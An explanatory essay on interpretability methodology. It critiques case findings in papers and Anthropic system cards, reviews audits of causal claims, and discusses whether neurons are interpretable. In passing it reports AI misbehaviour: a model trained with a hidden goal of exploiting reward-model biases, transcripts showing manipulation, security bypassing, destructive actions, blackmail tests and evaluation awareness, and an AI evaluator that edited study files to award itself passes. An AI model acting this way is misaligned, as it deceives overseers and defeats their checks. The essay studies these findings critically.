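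A summary can also depend on which number the writer picks. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in three languages and described the three circuits as very similar. Of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified graph for every language. The researchers give both figures, but only in a note.

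Lindsey and colleagues' best-documented case concerns a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. The training texts described a fictional Oxford study that listed these biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only where the study or its biases came up. Lindsey and colleagues then presented 100 short questions and statements in the format of a conversation with an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, and one of the listed biases concerned poems.

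They also suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | 56% | 0% |

The last two rows come from 50 sampled replies in each condition. The researchers also report a result that fits the story less well. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but most of the influence towards that word came through routes that did not involve the bias features. Suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

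This is good reporting, and the numbers support a causal claim about each of the three conversations. The recap makes a broader claim, that the model is "thinking" about the biases "all the time" when it acts as an assistant. If the 100 exchanges were a random sample, they would rule out an activation rate below about 97% for short exchanges of that kind, but they provide no evidence about the fortieth turn of a long conversation. It would be more accurate to say that the feature was active in all 100 short exchanges tested.

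Readers also need to know which results could have come out differently. In these experiments, the researchers fix activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects on features before that layer are bound to match the graph, even if the graph is wrong about the model. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" therefore deserves more weight than a chart showing that suppressing one group of features weakened another.

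### System cards

A system card is a technical report that a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards now include interpretability findings, which matter more in practice than findings in a research paper because they are part of the public case for releasing the model.

Many of the natural language autoencoder case studies discussed earlier come from the alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Researchers typically started from a few transcripts in which the model had behaved oddly, then checked their findings by other methods.

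Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in their summary that the tool "helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviors", which is a fair description of the language-switching case. They also report cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". "Believed" is too strong, given Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial-looking prompts.

Researchers partly automated the selection of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026). *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, describes a pipeline that searched transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security.

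Flagging transcripts above a percentile threshold is better than waiting for someone to notice a strange one, but the threshold will flag some transcripts however well the model behaves. If a pipeline flags the top 1% of transcripts for each of 100 independent features, it will flag about 63% of all transcripts for at least one feature. A flag is therefore only a reason to read a transcript, and readers of the paper need to know how many transcripts the researchers flagged, how many they read, and how many of those showed nothing unusual.

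In one of the card's examples, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest". The feature may have been responding to the ordinary meaning of those words. The observation alone does not show that anything like guilt was present or influenced what the model did.

The card's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, provides stronger evidence because it includes interventions. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a companion summary, researchers steered the model against representations of being tested or monitored. The model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, it showed misaligned behaviour less often than two unsteered models, Opus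 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Steering the model in random directions with the same strength would show how much of the increase came from disturbing the model.

The same summary reports evaluation awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios and concludes that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. That conclusion holds only if the tools rarely miss evaluation awareness. In the blackmail test of Opus 4.6, the text explanations missed it even though it was explicit in the model's written output.

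By the summer, the summaries contained stronger claims. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". A reader could take this to mean that features for wrongdoing were active during these actions, that the model could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, or that it knew it was doing wrong and carried on. Feature activity on the transcripts would be enough to establish the first reading. The second would need comparisons with similar actions that the user had allowed, and it is hard to say what would establish the third.

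Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed every transcript in a behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. Reviewing every transcript removes the problem of hand-picked transcripts, at least within the audit. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

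The pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the figure leaves the prevalence of awareness unclear. On the scoring scale, a score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts connect the awareness to a choice the model made. Scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence and awareness that had no connection to the model's actions, so the share of transcripts with some sign of awareness could be well above 43%.

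The score's definition also contains a causal claim, that the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". A judge that reads a transcript alongside the readouts can find this plausible, but establishing it would require changing the awareness and seeing whether the choice changes. cheema makes a related complaint that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. An easy check on the judge would be to give it readouts from a different transcript and count how often it still awards a 6.

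Outsiders can't run that check, but they can review the documents. The Centre for AI Security and Safety did this in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards are.

### The criticism of anecdote

Words such as "guilt" and "aware" have caused problems in earlier research. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits too quickly and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

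In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a compound word, or she may have named the water and then the bird. That one observation can't show which. Another team reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of his signs imitated what his trainer had just signed. A close parallel in interpretability is a feature that seems to reveal a model's state of mind but is responding to a word in the prompt.

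A 2026 position paper on anthropomorphic misalignment research makes a similar criticism and records two replies. One is that exploratory studies have their own value because, as Olah and Jermyn argue, researchers may not know which hypotheses to test. The other is that it can be right to act on early evidence if the possible harm is severe enough.

The precautionary reply is right about what to do. Suppose a developer can prevent a harm by delaying a release, and the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of the harm is more than 1 in 1,000, and a single worrying transcript could easily raise it that far. But this reasoning doesn't require the developer to believe the finding, so it doesn't justify describing the finding as established. A developer who reports a worry with a 2% chance of being true as a discovery will find it harder to get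 attention for the next worry.

Precaution also doesn't justify relying on reassuring findings. If a feature for deception doesn't activate in one transcript, treating that as evidence of honesty could make a release more dangerous. Supporting a reassuring finding requires evidence of how often the tools miss deception.

### Two audits

Complaints about individual sentences don't show how common the problem is. Two teams have tried to measure it across many studies.

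In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from an experiment. For activation patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, as it did in Makelov and colleagues' small network. Lin and Liu's slogan, "validation is not identification", means that a large effect shows that something changed, but explaining why requires a further assumption.

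None of 10 well-known papers had a section on identification assumptions, and neither did any of a further 30. Both figures need careful interpretation. The first 10 papers were picked by hand and coded by one person, and six of them partly discussed their assumptions without giving them a separate section.

The second figure shows very little, because the coders of the 30 papers worked from the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They could hardly have found a section in the body of a paper.

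Lin and Liu also asked whether papers treated a good score on some measure as causal support without stating the assumptions needed. Among the 10 papers, five did so fully and three partly. The other two, which distinguished a good score from causal support, were both studies of how such methods fail. Among the 30 papers, 19 or 26 did so, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders.

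There were many disagreements. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, for a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu take this low agreement as support for their case, because it suggests that papers do not state assumptions in a recognisable form. It might equally mean that the coding rules were vague, or that abstracts contain too little information to judge.

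The audit is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, as the paper partly acknowledges, but its recommendation doesn't depend on that. The paper recommends that authors state whether a claim is causal and how the experiment supports it, number their assumptions, explain what would count against each one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For a case finding, this could be done in a paragraph.

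In the other audit, *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and works through a checklist. They applied it to 30 studies, of which people wrote 10 and an AI agent produced 20. Half of the AI-produced studies were replications of known results, and half addressed open questions.

About 80% of the studies failed at least one check for consistency between their claims, plans and evidence, and over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. The most common consistency failure was a missing significance test. In 23% of the studies, the conclusions were not sufficiently justified.

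Some of the examples are startling. In an AI-written study of the Mary and John task, the agent concluded that its results "strongly supports" a proposed circuit. On its own, that circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means that it leaned slightly towards the wrong one. In another AI-written study, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts of the model. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. (On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72, so the shortcut had made the result look worse.)

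The overall failure rates are probably somewhat inflated because each study went through the evaluator three times and passed a check only if it passed every time. If a sound study had a 10% chance of a false alarm on each run, and the runs were independent, it would fail that check 27% of the time. In early runs, the evaluator also sometimes edited a study's files so that it could award a pass.

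Human judges rated the findings of Bai and colleagues' evaluator highly and agreed with it more than 80% of the time. The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 failures the judges had found, and it found 51 more. The judges were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each study, so adding independent judges would be useful. When Bai and colleagues prevented the evaluator from running code or gave it only the written report, its agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average, which suggests that a case finding may be hard to judge from its write-up alone.

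An exact measurement on one prompt doesn't need a significance test, and a checklist that requires a *p*-value for it would encourage researchers to add a meaningless test. But a conclusion that contradicts the data is a fault in any study.

### Proposals for public review

Lan and colleagues propose a review system built around a public website where people can post results too small for a paper, such as failed replications, partial results and short criticisms. At present, these tend to disappear into chat servers and social media threads. Researchers would use these posts to write shared guidelines, which they would revise as methods changed. An early version of the advice on cherry-picking is to test on random or complete sets of data and to report the negative cases.

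Another proposal is software that records which claims depend on which others. If someone showed that a feature's label was wrong, the software would warn everyone following a claim that relied on that label.

The proposed website would suit case findings well. Someone who suppresses a published feature in a new conversation and sees no change has learned something useful in ten minutes, but no journal would publish the result. Enough posts reporting such tests could show whether a feature has a general role, although people may be more likely to post surprising results than dull ones. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the website depends on attracting users. It would do little for system cards, which mostly concern closed models.

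Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and leave everything else open, in response to the common objection that standards stifle a young field. They cite a precedent from biology called MIAME, which lists the minimum information that researchers should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. MIAME covers only what to report, so researchers are free to choose which experiment to run.

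### Two reports of one finding

A similar list for case findings could be short. The invented "user is a beginner" finding shows what it would have to include. Here is how an enthusiastic researcher might report it:

> We found the feature our chatbot uses to recognise beginners. It activated just before the chatbot stopped using jargon and switched to a simple analogy. Language models assess their users without saying so and adapt to them.

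The first sentence presents the feature's label as a fact about what the chatbot knows. The second treats the feature's activity as a cause and gives the feature a general role. The third extends the result to all language models. The only evidence for these claims is that one feature was active at one point in one conversation.

A report that matches its evidence needs an intervention, and it needs to be longer. This one uses the invented result from the small replication described earlier, with further invented details:

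> We read 30 programming conversations with version 2 of our chatbot and chose one in which it changed its explanation halfway through. About 1,000 of our SAE's features were active just before the change. We read the labels of the 50 strongest and picked "user is a beginner" because it fitted. A language model had written that label after seeing the feature's top 20 passages. We regenerated the reply 50 times as normal and 50 times with the feature set to zero on every token. A rater who did not know which replies were which found an everyday analogy in 40 of the normal replies and 12 of those with the feature set to zero. At half the feature's usual strength, 27 of 50 replies contained an analogy. When we instead set each of 20 random features of similar strength to zero, between 35 and 44 of 50 did. In this conversation, the feature made an analogy more likely. We assume that setting it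 to zero did not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. The user also apologised, so the feature may respond to apologies. We have not tested other conversations, SAEs or models.

The table lists the facts that such a report must state.

| Fact | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The model version and the SAE | Another version or SAE may not contain the feature. |
| How many conversations the researchers read, and why they chose this one | A striking case means less after a long search. |
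| How many features were active, and how many labels they read | With enough labels, one will fit by chance. |
| Who or what wrote the label, and from which passages | The label may fit only a narrow range of text. |
| What they changed, where and by how much | A different intervention can give a different result. |
| The results with and without the change, and how many replies each rests on | One regenerated reply could differ by luck. |
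| Who scored the replies, and whether they knew which was which | Raters tend to see what they expect. |
| What happened with random features | Almost any damage can change a reply. |
| The assumptions and rival explanations that remain | They show what to test next. |
| Which of the four kinds of claim the researchers are making | Readers will otherwise assume the broadest. |

Researchers already have most of these facts, so they can report them without extra work. The exception is the number of conversations and labels they read, which is easy to lose track of unless they keep count from the start.

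A system card or an abstract may have room for only one sentence about a case finding, but that sentence can still be accurate: "In one conversation, suppressing a feature labelled 'user is a beginner' cut the number of replies with an everyday analogy from 40 in 50 to 12 in 50."

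## Can many case readings support a claim about whole models?

Many case readings can support a claim about a whole model if the researchers report how they chose the cases, what counted as understanding one, and how often they failed. Nick Cammarata made such a claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, before all of those details were available. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He describes the essay as informal and as "a working hypothesis".

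If the hypothesis is right, researchers could often study neurons directly instead of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first. That would remove one source of doubt about case findings, because everyone who studies a given model has the same neurons, while two SAEs trained on that model can contain different features.

### Two famous cases, read again

Researchers moved away from studying individual neurons partly because of two cases in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the curve detectors. One was neuron 4e:55, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

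Cammarata's team now thinks this neuron detects a V shape, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay. Pointed fox faces, flames, car fronts and the spreading jets of a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The team blames the old reading on feature visualisation. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the generated images picked up whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was detecting. The newer version of the technique generates images that activate the network more like real photographs do.

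"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" if it predicts how the neuron responds to new pictures. A plain drawn V should activate it, and a cat with its ears out of the frame should activate it much less. Such tests are needed because a broad enough description can fit almost any mixture of pictures. The suppression by round shapes helps support "V shape", since nobody would have predicted it from "cats and cars".

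The second case was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. After retracing the circuit and cutting some of its connections, the team concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be dogs or cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination that supposedly stored the car, and that this was the only circuit of its kind the two researchers published, "and the only one I ever saw".

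That account shows how one case can come to support a belief about networks in general. Reinterpreting the case removes that support, but it doesn't show that neurons never mix unrelated concepts. Surveys of many neurons had also provided evidence for the belief. In 2023, the median neuron in an Anthropic study of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes these results to weak tools and old models.

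### From cases to percentages

Early researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata reports in the essay that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret after he made ordinary architectural improvements, of the kind that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might cover many kinds of car.

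A claim about a whole layer is less open to cherry-picking than a claim about a famous neuron. Cammarata has put the model online, so anyone can draw neurons at random and try to describe them. At 95% confidence, 299 successes in a row would rule out a success rate below 99%.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the architecture, because the tools also changed. 高 reports that the new tools made the original InceptionV1 much easier to read too. But its deep layers still look messy when Cammarata retrains it, so the architecture probably matters. Raters could settle the question by using the same tools on neurons from both networks without knowing which network each neuron came from.

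Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting features related to its existing ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He followed the least legible neurons he could find in the retrained InceptionV1 and concluded that they, too, had extended to related features. Choosing the hardest cases is a good way to look for counterexamples.

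A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. In 高's illustration, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. The order of events during training can test a proposed chain. The chain in which "diy" leads to "do it yourself" would be wrong if the neuron in that case had responded to "do it yourself" first.

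Cammarata also tried to force a network into superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining it from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer. But the layer detects simple shapes, so a mixture of its concepts would be easier to describe than a mixture of unrelated concepts such as poetry and dice.

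The main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

The passage with these figures doesn't give the number of neurons behind them. According to a footnote, the share depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the rater still considers. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In sets that the team examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but Cammarata calls these sets "relatively small samples". He doesn't think a single score matters much, but included one because early reviewers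 wanted a rough number.

The same footnote describes a problem with how the team judged neurons. An automated tool had listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron often activates when the next word is "boat". When the researchers look closely at such "unrelated jobs", they almost always find an explanation of this kind. But checking only the apparent failures can raise the reported success rate and never lower it. Suppose a tool passes 900 of 1,000 neurons, 90 of them wrongly, and fails 100, 50 of them wrongly. The true success rate is 86%, but someone who rechecked only the failures would report 95%.

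It is also misleading to compare the new percentages directly with the old ones, because they measure different things.

| Figure | What counted as success | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% of GPT-2 neurons (2023) | A short explanation captures over half of the variation in the neuron's activity | GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and the project scored them |
| 99–100% of the last layer of the improved InceptionV1 | The neuron is "easily interpretable" | Cammarata's team |
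| About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | Cammarata's team, partly with an automated tool |

The first row's standard comes from *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post that gives the count as 5,203 out of 307,000. A neuron could have one clear function and still fail to meet that standard if the explanation did not predict how strongly the neuron activates on each word. So some of the rise from 1.7% to 90% may come from the change in standard.

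### The first reactions

The essay drew both excitement and scepticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the views of three sceptics. Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist who favours benchmarks, called the essay hardly more than a hunch and said the underlying problems are as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

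"Hunch" is harsher than "working hypothesis", but the two are close in meaning. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, though they appear to conflict, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how a model works. In the small networks that combined rearrangements, researchers had correctly described individual neurons before anyone worked out how the neurons together produced the answer. Hilton's basis for the 0.01% isn't in the news summary, so the figure is best read as a judgement that the share is tiny.

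Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that the work is not a full solution. He accepted that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and said that technical results on modern language models would follow.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in those results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership. Goodfire's commercial interest makes measurements and outside checks more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the claim.

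### From reading to measurement

The technical results came out on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They asked whether a few strong activations account for most of the effect, whether each neuron has only a few functions, and whether a short description can predict what a neuron does.

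On the first question, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero each time the model ran, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But the loss is an average, so particular skills could have declined more, and they treat restoring the model's reasoning after this pruning as a separate problem.

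To identify a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it in different contexts and how later neurons use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping patterns this way is a better standard than a reader's sense of what belongs together, because it depends on what the neuron does in the network. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have unrelated functions.

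For the third question, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The abstract reports three tests of these descriptions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection: a judge model uses the description to predict whether the neuron will activate in a passage | 95% accuracy, with random text for comparison |
| Simulation: a model predicts the activation on each token, and the prediction replaces the real value | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, where activations are high |
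| Input synthesis: a model writes new text to activate the neuron | Activates neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Detection is the easiest test, because telling a passage about Colorado from a random one takes little more than spotting the word. A harder version would replace the random passages with passages about Utah. Detection accuracy also means less for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, about 98% of the passages the judge picks out would be false alarms.

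Simulation is more demanding, since the prediction has to work inside the model. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage, and the best possible simulation could repair 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean the simulation repaired about 5.8. Input synthesis uses new text, so it guards against labels that fit only the passages someone read. It shows what can activate a neuron very strongly, but it could miss a second function.

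The study also includes baselines built from random directions, which matter because annotators of BERT saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as for neurons. The abstract doesn't report the result of this comparison or the score on a test that classifies activations by mode. Both would be better evidence than the 95% figure on whether neurons are special and whether the descriptions separate their functions.

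Together, the measurements support the essay's central claim for the strong activations of one modern language model. They don't confirm the 90% figure, which came from a different model and a different way of counting. They also don't test the claims about InceptionV1 or the idea that recursive generalization explains most mixtures. The essay also promised more detail on models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, which is far larger than the model in the study.

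### Checks from outside Goodfire

Other researchers had already found signs that neurons are more useful than their reputation suggests. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. This may be one reason a specialist would not see the October essay as a large update.

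inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, or dense, models, by between 1.4 and 6 times.

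So even with a good label for every neuron, a researcher would still have hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from on a single token, and some would fit any given explanation by chance. If researchers did not understand 3% of these neurons in the largest Gemma model, they would be missing about 8,600 per token.

inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure depends on what Goodfire counted. In the Goodfire model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert alone. Counting the shared expert as well, they kept about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share that the model needs down to 12%, which is still sparse.

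In two other models with routers, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the sorting of tokens into groups. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide a different kind of support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" when the prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description does not mention John, so someone reading only the inputs might have called it an arbitrary mixture. In the cases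 they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different occasions.

Even if most neurons are legible, other parts of a model may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models at or near full capacity to compress extra concepts into the residual stream but not into neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

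The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that an original aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's description can be accurate on ordinary text but fail on the rare prompts that a safety team cares about. testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on companies' closed models, but expects that at least some of the techniques do.

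inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim next with a labelling study. If the true share is near 90%, about 400 neurons drawn at random would be enough to estimate it to within 3 percentage points. The raters would need a rule for what counts as one job before they saw any neurons, and a set of random directions mixed in without their knowledge. It would also be worth publishing every neuron they could not explain, with a measure of how much each one affects the model's output, because a few percent of neurons could matter more than their number suggests.
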